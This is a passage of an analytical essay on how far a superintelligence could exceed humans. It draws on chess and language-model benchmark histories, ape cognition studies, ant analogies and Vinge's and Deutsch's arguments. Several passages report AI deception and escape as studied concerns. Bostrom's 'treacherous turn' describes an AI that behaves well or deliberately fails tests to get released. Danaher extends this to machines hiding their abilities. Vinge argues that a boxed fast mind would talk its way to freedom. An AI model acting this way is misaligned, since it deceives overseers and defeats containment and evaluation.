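- *The brain's hardware has other purposes.* A person who catches a ball performs very complicated calculations without noticing, but most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares this to a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, and who builds a slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Good chess players may have found a way to use more of the underlying machine. Driving is a problem for this theory, since it uses abilities that the brain does have built in, and self-driving cars in 2017 still seemed stuck somewhere between the worst and best human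 drivers.
- *Machines mix strengths and weaknesses.* A program that is far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others could come out somewhere in the middle. Alexander thinks this happens, but he finds it odd that the average would land inside the human range so often.
- *The human range really is enormous.* He imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Most of the progress from mouse to Einstein would then take place among people. The whales are his precedent, since two subspecies of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do.

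The whale example depends on subtracting sizes. If we divide them instead, an elephant is vastly larger than a bacterium, but one blue whale is only somewhat larger than another. Alexander's other evidence for the enormous range is brain volume, which ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men. He says this difference is about the same as that between the smallest of these brains and a chimpanzee's, but he puts chimpanzee brains at 275 to 500, which makes that gap at least 550, compared with 450 among the men. He also acknowledges that volume is a weak guide to intelligence.

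### How long machines took to cross the range

Machines have gone from beginner to expert at several tasks, and AI Impacts (2020) has published estimates of how long each transition took. Chess has the best records. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts from 1957, when the first complete chess program may already have played like a human beginner, with an Elo rating of about 800. It counts to 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, higher than any person had achieved. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match nine years earlier, but winning one match does not prove that it was the stronger player overall.

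Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that AI took more than 30 years to cross that range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives three years for recognising objects in photographs, though its human standard consists of five volunteers and the better of two trained annotators. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* covers the diagnosis of an eye disease from photographs of the retina. She says in her summary that software took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the programs she describes date from 1996 and 2016.

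| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than any person | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner | Better than any person | Over 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner | Better than any person | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below expert | Slightly above expert | 10 to 20 years |
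| Recognising objects in photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

These figures are evidence against a machine passing from ordinary to exceptional performance overnight. However, most of them come from games, and they depend on how hard people were working on each problem and how fast computers were improving. The philosopher Magnus Vinding points out in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that computing power grew about a millionfold between the first programs that could beat a novice at chess and the one that beat Kasparov. The time a machine takes can also be half a century or a few hours, depending on whether one counts the research or only the final training run. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero went from random moves to stronger play than the leading chess program of the day in about four hours of training, but people had needed decades of research before they could write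 it.

Vinding uses chess to compare the human range with the space above it. An early beginner has a rating of around 300, the best human rating is 2882, and some estimates put perfect play at about 3600. Human ratings would then span about 2,600 points, with only about 700 above them. AI Impacts, however, knows of no particular upper bound on chess performance. Much of the human range in chess also reflects study. A clever adult who learned the rules yesterday is still a beginner, so the gap between beginner and champion doesn't measure the gap in intelligence between the village idiot and Einstein. Rating points also depend on the game as much as on the players, so the proportions may not hold in physics or politics.

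### What language models add

Language models provide a better test because they attempt many of the tasks that people do. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* uses scores on technical and scientific tests to place models and groups of people on one scale. By its estimates, the best models passed the average person in December 2022, a skilled generalist in February 2024 and an expert in the relevant field in May 2025, about two and a half years after passing the average person.

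On this scale, the average person scores 0.55, a domain expert 2.54 and a top performer, such as a Fields Medal winner, 4.53. The gap between an expert and a top performer is therefore as big as the one between an average person and an expert. This looks more like Hofstadter's picture than Yudkowsky's, but most of the human groups are based on only two to four scores. The researchers also left out eight tests that are easy for people and hard for models, because including them put the average person ahead of the experts.

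A later analysis by the same lab, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaces the single scale with four. At the end of August 2026, the best models had probably passed every human group, including top performers, on questions of scientific knowledge and reasoning. The researchers suspect this reflects broad recall more than skill at doing science. On long practical tasks done without help, the best models were only just reaching the level of a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. Four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which shifted by years some of the forecast dates for models overtaking those groups.

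*Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions* uses the scores of 21 language models and finds almost straight-line improvement from the level of good 13- and 14-year-old pupils to graduate-level questions, with no sudden jump at any human level. None of this resembles Alexander's example of one day in January 2040.

Yudkowsky has accepted part of this criticism. In 2025 someone wrote on social media that the chart's tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had proved completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, but that it was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He added that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

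Buck Shlegeris, who had co-written the study of how well people predict text, discussed the reply online. He had thought the chart was the most obvious case of Yudkowsky and his allies being badly wrong about how AI would develop. Another participant objected that the essay was about how large differences in intelligence could be in principle, not how long AI would take to cross them. Shlegeris agreed that he had been sloppy. Yudkowsky then said that Shlegeris had understood him correctly the first time. Yudkowsky said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, and had not thought that either of them was discussing how vast the space above Einstein was.

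Others in the discussion defended the chart by citing how language models learn. Developers train them on human writing, so they come to resemble people quickly and may then improve more slowly, because very good writing is scarcer than ordinary writing. If so, models have spent years within the human range because of their training material, and a machine that learned in another way might cross that range faster. This is possible, but it makes the chart hard to test, since a defender could blame any slow crossing on the learning method.

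### From chimpanzee to person

Another argument starts from the gap between chimpanzees and people. Human brains are roughly three times the size of a great ape's, and people have built cities and flown to the Moon, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. If a threefold increase made that difference, the argument goes, a mind with a further threefold advantage might be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees, and computers could have a far greater advantage than that.

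Whether a chimpanzee's brain is closer to a mouse's or a person's depends on how the difference is measured. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues estimate that a mouse has about 71 million neurons, a chimpanzee about 28 billion and a person about 86 billion. As a ratio, the step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger, at about 400 times compared with only three times from chimpanzee to person. By subtraction, the step from chimpanzee to person is larger, at 58 billion extra neurons compared with 28 billion. Alexander finds the same ambiguity in the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain with what its body size would predict. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5, so the first step is larger as a ratio and the second is larger by subtraction. Neither method shows how much ability an extra neuron adds.

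The argument also assumes that bigger brains made people better at thinking in general. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested that assumption in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose that age because such children can talk but have had no schooling. Each participant took three to five hours to complete the tasks, over several days. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as an experimenter moved it, judging which of two amounts was larger or choosing a tool that would work. Others were about the social world, such as copying a solution, understanding a pointing gesture or working out what someone was trying to do.

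The children scored about twice as high as either species of ape on the social tasks, but on the physical tasks they beat only the orangutans and tied with the chimpanzees. If people simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better than both species on both kinds of task.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
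| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people have a special talent for learning from one another, which lets children absorb the skills of their group. But they note that the children also beat the apes at physical tasks that required judging causes before acting, such as inferring from a rattle which cup held the food. The human speciality might therefore be a grasp of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

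The equal scores are limited evidence because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their mental growth ahead of them. Herrmann and colleagues attribute much of the later difference to culture, but a maturing brain could also explain some of it, and the experiment can't separate the two.

In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tasks to 13 macaques and 5 baboons. These monkeys have much smaller brains than apes but did about as well. The chimpanzees beat the macaques only at spatial understanding and tool use. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens also did about as well as great apes. Perhaps brain size matters less than people suppose, or perhaps the tasks aren't sensitive enough to detect real differences between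 species. If they aren't, the tie between children and chimpanzees is weaker evidence of similar ability than it seems. Schmitt and colleagues warn that the tests' designers had human skills in mind.

### Language and accumulated culture

Herrmann and colleagues think that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills. If they are right, comparing a chimpanzee with a modern engineer is misleading, because the engineer has not only a larger brain but also language, schooling, books and the results of thousands of years of other people's work. The first members of our species presumably had much the same capacity to learn as people today, but they did not develop modern technology.

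Vinding goes further, arguing that the step from chimpanzees to people can't happen again. He describes it as two moves from zero to one: from no symbolic language to one in which people could do physics, and from no technology that builds on earlier technology to a great deal of it. A future mind can improve on human science, but it can't go from no science to some, because people have already done that. Physicists can already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a superintelligence could improve those predictions only slightly. Vinding concludes that the gap between AI and people will not be like the gap between people and chimpanzees.

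Vinding is right that the first invention of language can't be repeated, but that doesn't show that language and cumulative technology were the only steps of this kind. A chimpanzee could not have listed language among the abilities it lacked, and Bostrom's quality superintelligence might likewise have some faculty that no person has thought of. Nobody has evidence that such a faculty exists, but Vinding has none that it is impossible.

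Improvements to an existing ability can also be very large. People are much worse at predicting the course of a disease or an economy than the motion of the planets, which is one of the easiest things in science to predict. A better mind might improve a lot on those harder predictions. AI systems could also change how culture accumulates. A surgeon needs years to teach surgery to someone else, whereas a company can copy a whole trained model. If culture rather than brainpower gave people their advantage over apes, machines that pass on knowledge more easily could gain a further advantage in the same way.

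The cultural explanation weakens one argument for a vast gap between a superintelligence and people, but leaves the size of that gap open. It does show that one cannot attribute the whole difference between a chimpanzee's achievements and a modern person's to a brain three times larger, and then extrapolate from that.

### What evolution was selecting for

In the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a different objection to the same extrapolation. Evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction, and making technology did little for either, so chimpanzees are bad at it largely because they were never selected for it. If evolution had instead spent millions of years selecting apes for skill at technology, with little success, and a slightly larger brain had then suddenly produced engineers, that would suggest that small improvements to a mind can cause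 huge jumps in what it can do. AI developers deliberately select for useful abilities at every stage, so Christiano expects each system to be somewhat more useful than the last, with no sudden leap like the one from apes to people.

The progress of language models so far fits this fairly well. It has been steady across most of the skills researchers have tracked. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does find a clear speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but mainly in programming and mathematics, which AI companies had targeted and where a computer can easily check answers.

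The best reply to Christiano is that evolution wasn't selecting people for science either. Selection for hunting, talking and getting along with others produced brains that could also do physics, which suggests that a mind can acquire very powerful abilities as a by-product of training for something else. AI developers who measure only the abilities they are aiming at could miss such abilities. The human case shows that these jumps are possible, but a single case can't show how common they are.

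Christiano's argument against sudden leaps in progress also gives some support to the modest claim that the human level is not a natural stopping place. If evolution never selected hard for technological ability, then people are unlikely to be near the best that a mind could do at technology, just as someone who wins a race without training has probably not run the fastest time possible.

### Why neither distance measures the room above

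Comparisons between existing minds don't show how intelligent a mind could be. Suppose researchers agreed on a scale that puts the chimpanzee at 20, an average person at 100 and Einstein at 200. The highest possible score could still be 210 or 2 million, and the same would be true if they put Einstein at 101. To find the top of the scale, they would need to know something about the limits on minds.

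The width of the human range matters mainly for forecasting. It helps determine how long machines will be better than some people and worse than others at a given task, and so how much time people will have to get used to them. Evidence from games and language models suggests this period will last years or decades with the methods used so far.

If Grace is right that much of the variation in human intelligence comes from harmful mutations, that variation is a little evidence that people could be more intelligent than Einstein. Everyone carries some of these mutations, so they probably hold back even the most intelligent people. Alexander cites a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering, taken to its limit, could produce people a hundred standard deviations above average in intelligence. The calculation assumes that the effects of many small genetic improvements would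 keep adding up far beyond anything researchers have observed, and no test could produce a meaningful score that high. But even if the true figure were a small fraction of Hsu's, the most intelligent people could be well short of what a human brain can do.

People have brains three times the size of those of chimpanzees, along with language and culture, and they have achieved enormously more. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a machine with modest advantages over people would achieve only modestly more. But this is a single case that arose under conditions that may not recur, and it can't be used to estimate how far a superintelligence would outstrip people.

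## What ants could predict about people, and people about a superintelligence

An ant crossing a construction site cannot know that the people around it are building a hospital. Many writers on AI expect people to understand a superintelligence about as poorly, and they use the ant to support the premise that a lesser mind cannot see how far a greater one exceeds it. Unlike the comparison with chimpanzees, which is mainly about what a greater mind can achieve, the comparison with ants is mainly about what a lesser mind can know.

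People use the ant analogy to make three different claims. The first is that a lesser mind cannot predict a greater one. The second is that a superintelligence would be as far above people as people are above ants. The third is that a superintelligence could harm people out of indifference, as builders do to ants when they pour concrete over ant hills without any ill will.

Whether a machine cares about people has no bearing on how far it could outstrip them. It could be devoted to people or indifferent to them whether it was slightly or vastly more intelligent. Whether people could predict a superintelligence and how far ahead of them it would be are both relevant, but the two questions are easy to confuse. Someone who agrees that an ant can't predict people may conclude that a superintelligence would be as far ahead of people as people are of ants, although nobody has argued for that.

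### The argument from ants

Written out in full, the argument about prediction runs as follows:

1. Ants cannot foresee what people do, because they lack the necessary concepts.
2. A superintelligence would stand to people as people stand to ants.
3. Therefore people cannot foresee what a superintelligence would do, or how far it would exceed them.

Ants cannot foresee what people do, but they also cannot foresee a flood, which has no intelligence. In an essay on why people don't trade with ants, Grace (2023) collects examples of what ants can do. Leafcutter ants farm a fungus, and if one kind of leaf poisons the fungus, the colony stops collecting that leaf. The ants apparently respond to a chemical signal, which requires no idea of what a poison is. As far as anyone can tell, ants have no theories about anything. They may therefore fail to predict people because they lack a general capacity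 that people have, and the size of the gap in intelligence may have little to do with it.

People do have theories, including theories about minds unlike their own. They may still lack some of the concepts a superintelligence would use. Whether some ideas will always be beyond human understanding is a separate dispute. But missing some concepts is a much smaller handicap than being unable to form any. For example, a patient who knows no pharmacology can still predict that a pill will bring down a fever.

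The second premise assumes what is in dispute. A machine could count as a superintelligence without being as far above people as people are above ants. The argument gives no reason to think intelligence can go that far beyond the human level, so anyone who doubts this need not accept the premise.

### Why people don't trade with ants

The premise also lumps together many differences between people and ants that might not exist between machines and people. Grace discusses one of them, starting from the remark "we don't trade with ants", which people offer as a reason to think that a powerful AI would not bother to bargain with humanity. She rejects the usual explanation, that ants have nothing people want. She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar, and guesses that they would work for $5. From the speed at which meat ants strip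 a carcass, she reckons that a colony that size could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria every day. Ants could also clean the insides of pipes, where people can hardly reach.

Grace concludes that people don't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what they want done or what they would give them in return. AI systems can communicate with people, so this obstacle would not arise.

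Being able to communicate matters for prediction as well as for trade. A person can ask a machine what it intends to do and why, and then check the answer against what it does, while an ant can't ask a builder what a trench is for. The machine might lie, or simplify so much that the answer is of little use, but people would still have a source of evidence that ants lack.

Grace considers the objection that a superintelligence would think in concepts so far beyond ours that it could not really communicate with us. She answers that a useful exchange needs very few shared concepts. If people could tell ants "go over there and we won't kill you", both sides would gain a great deal. This is a good answer for bargains and warnings, but it helps much less in judging how far a superintelligence could outstrip people, because ants could understand the warning and still have no idea how much cleverer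 the people were.

### Humans in the service of ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses a series of short fictional memoirs to imagine that ants had somehow got people to serve them, and that people did what the ants would want, judged by the ants' own concepts. He chose fiction because his subject is the options that no human could think of, so nobody can give a direct example of one.

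In one memoir, the humans build bridges for ant colonies and throw spears at anteaters. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans carry on with their tasks. The ants have never asked for a theory of infectious disease, so the humans have never developed one.

Another group of humans has more freedom and feels deep satisfaction whenever it kills an anteater next to a colony. These humans cover much of the land with anteater farms. They release the anteaters beside the colonies and spear them, usually before the anteaters have eaten many ants. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and the humans could not explain the farms to them afterwards.

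Several of the memoirs describe attempts to prevent this sort of outcome. Humans who are allowed only to give information learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain a fungus that is destroying the colonies. Humans who are allowed to act, but only in ways the ants would recognise, lead infected ants away from the nest but are forbidden to develop an antifungal treatment. In the last memoir, the Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what people understand, and decides that some of them would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

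These stories improve on the simple version of the analogy because they show what kind of mistake the ants would make. The ants never considered anteater farms at all, unlike a forecaster who considers rain but misjudges its probability. Conitzer contrasts this with the usual cautionary tales about AI, such as the machine that turns everything into paperclips, where readers can see what went wrong and feel that somebody should have thought of it. He suggests that with a superintelligence, people might never know what had happened to them.

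However, Conitzer openly assumes the second premise in the memoirs. He defines his superintelligence as being roughly to people what people are to ants, and he accepts that AI researchers may be working on something more modest, such as a machine that understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. With effort and help, people could still give useful opinions on that machine's decisions. Conitzer doubts that AI will stop there, partly because human beings appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near a peak in intelligence. Even if he is right, there may be far less room above people than between people and ants.

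### The wall across the future

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge came to a similar view through writing fiction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital, includes his account of wanting to write a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected an attempt at something similar and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge described other science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable. He called the arrival of superhuman intelligence "a point where our models must be discarded".

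Vinge distinguished weakly superhuman minds, which correspond to Bostrom's speed superintelligence, from strongly superhuman ones, which are better in some way besides speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind, which people can picture by imagining themselves with more time.

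On the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), Yudkowsky distinguished two versions of Vinge's thesis. The milder version is that minds better than ours would make the future far stranger than new gadgets would. The stronger version is that the future after superintelligence is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who knew what such a mind would do would have to be at least as intelligent.

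Vinge himself seems to have held a view closer to the milder version. The economist Robin Hanson gathered comments from 13 people in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* and then opened the debate to a mailing list. In *Singularity*, a message to that list, Hanson (1998) reported being mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he still liked the word. In a later message, also titled *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. He then ranked several possible futures by likelihood, while admitting that betting on them was foolish.

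### Playing a stronger opponent

The argument for the stronger version is easiest to examine in chess. Suppose a club player faces a program rated 2,000 Elo points above her. She can expect to score about one point in every 100,000 games. How much can she predict?

At one point in the game she can predict the program's move with certainty. Its king is on h1, behind its own pawns on g2 and h2, and its only other piece is a knight on h3. She moves her rook to e1, giving check. The king has no safe square and nothing can take the rook, so the program's only legal move is to block the check by moving the knight to g1. A child who had just learned the rules could predict that move, and could also play it as well as the program does.

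Earlier in the game, with most of the pieces still on the board, the program had 30 legal moves. She could dismiss many of them as blunders, and her best guess in positions like this might be right 40% of the time. *Data Science Lessons From a Predictive Chess Model* describes a statistical model that also makes partial predictions, giving each possible move a probability and each probability a range of error. But if the game contains 30 such positions and her guesses are independent, a 40% success rate gives her a chance of 0.4³⁰, or about one in a trillion, of naming the program's move in all of them.

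She could not do much better than this without becoming a much better player. If she could name the program's move in every position, she could play as well as the program by making those moves herself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue, whose programmers had to give up the ability to predict its exact moves unaided when they built it.

She can predict the result, though. She will almost certainly lose, and she knew this before the first move.

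Her confidence that she will lose to Deep Blue doesn't come from her beliefs about its individual moves, as Arbital shows with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, she says how likely she thinks each legal move is, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. Her beliefs about the next move are identical for the two opponents, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a reasonable chance against RandomBlue, which will sooner or later play one of the bad moves to which she gave a small probability. If Deep Blue plays a move she thought unlikely, she should suspect that it has seen something she missed and expect to lose sooner, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue should make her expect to win sooner.

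Similarly, professional Go players thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was making mistakes when it was playing well, according to a commentary from the Future of Life Institute.

The argument from copying is valid, but it proves less than the stronger version of Vinge's thesis requires. It shows that a weaker player cannot predict *all* of a stronger player's moves. She may still predict some of them, and the argument doesn't address whether she can predict the game's result. *Event horizon thesis*, a short encyclopaedia entry on Vinge's idea, also notes that the argument does not rule out every prediction.

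The argument from copying also applies however small the gap is. The club player cannot predict every move of someone rated 70 points above her, who wins only slightly more often than she does when they play. If she could, she could play those moves herself and be just as good. Failing to predict a mind's actions is therefore no evidence that the mind is far ahead, or even that it is ahead at all. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Expected Creative Surprises* observed that nobody can predict an opponent who moves completely at random.

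In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky compares Kasparov with Mr. G, an imaginary grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and he would predict the same move for both in any given position. He believes Kasparov is better, so he expects Kasparov to win when they play each other, and results like these give information about the size of a gap in ability.

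The club player could not tell from her own results whether the program was 2,000 or 3,000 points above her, because she would lose practically every game either way. If she had only those results, the last part of the argument from ants would be right. But Elo ratings can measure such a lead through a chain of intermediate players, and intermediate AI systems might make it possible to measure a superintelligence's lead in the same way, at least on tasks where someone can score the results.

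### Outside the chessboard

Vinge's own essay contains a forecast of this kind. He argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up, even if its only advantage was speed. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking would feel like about 32 seconds to the masters. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with helpful advice that also led to freedom, though he didn't know what the advice would be.

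Whether such forecasts are reliable depends on what the forecaster knows about the other mind. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive, but not which turns they will take. To predict the arrival, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a journey and knows the roads. A commenter on the essay found this unremarkable, since anybody can predict next week's temperature in a room with a thermostat set to 20 degrees, but not when the heating will switch on.

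People could assume that a superintelligence was competent, since that is part of the definition, but they might be much less sure of its goal. Arbital suggests that they could still make some predictions. If explorers found a huge alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables, they could work out that it moved fluids and electricity efficiently without knowing what it was for. Similarly, many different goals require energy and materials, so people could make the very general prediction that a superintelligence would gather them, even if they knew little about what it wanted.

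A second difficulty is that knowing a goal lets people predict only what the goal covers. In chess, the goal of winning covers everything the players care about, and the rules limit what either side can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice who cannot imagine a chess program's strategies still knows that it won't knock over the board. Outside chess there may be no such limits, or none that people know about.

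Conitzer's anteater farms illustrate the problem. Suppose that an exceptionally thoughtful ant knew that its humans wanted to kill anteaters near the colony and were good at it. The ant could correctly predict that anteaters near the colony would die, but it would wrongly conclude that the colony was going to be safer. In the same way, a passenger can be sure of reaching the airport without knowing whether the driver will run a red light on the way.

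AlphaGo is a milder case. People expected a strong opponent to build a visible lead in territory early in the game, as strong human players tend to. But AlphaGo's only goal was to win, by any margin, and it did not need an early lead for that. People who correctly predicted that it would win could still be wrong about how the game would look along the way.

How much people could foresee about a superintelligence therefore depends on the question. They could predict with some confidence that it would beat them at a task with fixed rules and an agreed goal. They could predict much less about the side effects of a plan in the open world, and Conitzer is right that some of those might be things nobody had thought to ask about. Both limits would apply even if the machine were not as far above people as people are above ants, since an ordinary company using unfamiliar technology can cause side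 effects that nobody considered.

### The comparison with sceptical theism

Philosophers of religion have long appealed to the limits of their own minds. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher argues that some writers on AI make the same appeal as a group of religious philosophers and may face the same problems.

The religious debate is about suffering that seems to serve no purpose. In a standard example, a deer dies slowly in a forest fire and no one ever knows. Critics of religion argue that since nobody can see what greater good this could serve, it probably serves none, and that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reply that people know very little about what goods there are and how they depend on one another. God might have a reason beyond human understanding, so people's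 failure to see one is poor evidence that there isn't one.

Danaher finds the same pattern in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Some people propose keeping an advanced AI in a closed test environment until it has behaved well for long enough to be released. Bostrom objects that an AI with harmful goals might behave well only to get released, or might deliberately fail tests to hide how capable it was. He calls the later change of behaviour a "treacherous turn". In both debates, one side wants to infer how things are from how they seem, and the other replies that a far greater mind could have reasons or plans that people wouldn't detect.

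This reply is hard to confine to the cases it was meant for. Suppose a sceptical theist finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding. If people can't judge which suffering serves a greater good, the theist has no grounds for thinking that freeing the child would be for the best. Sceptical theists have answers to this, and Danaher doesn't say who is right. But he argues that Bostrom's objection extends in a similar way to machines that already exist. If a capable machine could hide its abilities, perhaps one is already doing so. Danaher's examples in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson.

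Danaher sees two ways to respond. One is to treat these consequences as absurd and conclude that the appeal to hidden plans has gone too far. People rightly expect the sun to rise even though past sunrises don't logically guarantee the next one, and perhaps they should trust repeated tests of machines in the same way. The other is to accept the consequences and conclude that people should be far more worried about AI than Bostrom is and should stop developing it. Danaher does not choose between them. He thinks the disagreement depends on whether the debate should consider any scenario that could happen or only those that someone has shown to be reasonably likely.

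Danaher is writing about a machine's intentions, but his question about standards applies equally to its abilities. The strong claim is only that the gap *could* be too large to bound or describe usefully. This could mean that nothing people know rules out such a gap, which is easy to accept but implies little. It could also mean that there is a serious chance of such a gap, which people would need evidence to believe. The ant analogy makes the first reading vivid, which can easily lead people to mistake a possible gap for a likely one.

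Machines that hide their abilities would also make the gap harder to measure. A system that holds back on a test could be capable of more than its result shows, so the result would set only a lower limit on its ability.

### Ignorance in both directions

The argument from ants also seems to defeat itself. Its second premise is that a superintelligence would be as far above people as people are above ants, but its conclusion is that people cannot tell how far above them a superintelligence would be. If the conclusion is true, nobody has grounds to assert the premise.

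People can compare ants with people because they understand a good deal about both. An ant can't make that comparison, so it can't conclude that people are immensely far above it. If people were like ants in this respect, they would have no basis for claiming that the gap between themselves and a superintelligence was enormous.

A defender of the argument can avoid the contradiction by claiming only that a superintelligence might, for all anyone knows, stand to people as people stand to ants. But this weakens the conclusion too, to the claim that the gap might be too large for people to predict what a superintelligence could do. If people know so little, the gap might also be fairly small. Ignorance widens the range of reasonable estimates at both ends, so it doesn't justify moving the whole range upwards.

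Widening a range of estimates can raise the average even when the middle estimate stays the same. Suppose a forecaster asks how many times faster than people a superintelligence would develop new drugs, and treats 5, 10 and 20 times as equally likely. The average is about 12. She then decides that she has been overconfident and treats 2, 10 and 50 times as equally likely. Her middle estimate is still 10, but the average has risen to about 21, because the high estimate rose by 30 while the low one fell by only 3. Someone who has to prepare for the most extreme outcome has good reason to pay attention to that change, but it doesn't help someone who only wants to know whether the advantage is more likely to be above or below 10.

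The figure of 50 also needs a basis beyond ignorance, which would justify 50 million just as well. It would help to find a limit that holds regardless of what the machine is thinking. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* looks for one in the way a ball bounces between three round obstacles, which is hard to predict because of the physics of the collisions, not the mind of the player.

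## Whether people could understand anything a superintelligence could

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues for universality, the claim that people could understand anything that any mind could, given enough time and the right tools. If he is right, a superintelligence might think far faster than people and remember far more, but none of its thoughts would be permanently beyond them. The gap would be one of degree rather than kind. People who compare humanity to ants usually assume instead that a superintelligence would have ideas no person could ever grasp.

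### What a universal machine can do

The argument starts from an idea Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing imagined a clerk calculating on squared paper and broke the clerk's work into its simplest steps. A Turing machine has a paper tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule covers one situation, such as reading a 1 while in state 3, and specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. With different tables, a machine can do different tasks, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list.

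Turing proved that a single computing machine can do the work of any other. This universal machine reads a coded description of another machine, along with that machine's data, from its tape, then looks up and carries out each step the other machine would take. Ordinary computers work on the same principle, so one laptop can run both a chess program and a tax program without rewiring. Above a low threshold, computers differ in speed and storage, but they could all finish the same calculations given unlimited time and storage.

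A person can follow a table of rules too, which suggests this argument:

1. A superintelligence's thinking would be a computation.
2. A person with unlimited time and paper can carry out any computation.
3. Therefore a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out all of a superintelligence's thinking.

Some philosophers deny the first premise, that thinking is computation, but anyone who expects an ordinary computer to become superintelligent will probably accept it. But the conclusion is only about carrying out steps. Deutsch's claim needs the further premise that whoever can carry out every computation can also understand anything.

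### From computing to explaining

Even simple systems can have computational universality, the ability to carry out any computation. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, squares on a grid turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. A large enough grid can imitate any computer, but nobody thinks the grid understands anything. Explanatory universality, the ability to find and grasp any explanation, must therefore take something more. A computer also needs someone to give it a program, whereas the first physicists to explain why stars shine had no program to follow.

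Deutsch has separate arguments for explanatory universality. One is the record of science. Human brains evolved to deal with food, danger and other people, yet people have worked out what powers the Sun and what atoms are made of, so they can explain far more than the problems their brains evolved to solve. He also points out that universality can appear suddenly. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their positions can express any whole number. Human thought might have made a similar jump. Finally, he thinks belief in a realm beyond explanation is no better than belief in the supernatural. He argues that if such a realm affected things people do understand, their explanations of those things would fail too.

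None of these arguments is conclusive. The record of science lists successes, so any truths beyond human reach would be missing from it. A system that is universal for one purpose can fall short for another. Ten digits can express every whole number, but no finite string of them gives the exact square root of two. An explanation can also work well without being complete. Newton's theory of gravity predicted the planets' motions very accurately for two centuries before anyone knew about curved spacetime.

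A better reason to take Deutsch seriously is that nobody can point to an explanation that an able and patient person could not learn in pieces. When an idea has too many parts to hold in mind, people write some of them down. Deutsch quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." But until recently every explanation came from a person, so we would have no such example even if Deutsch were wrong. Machines that produce their own results make his claim easier to test.

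### Truths that may be closed to people

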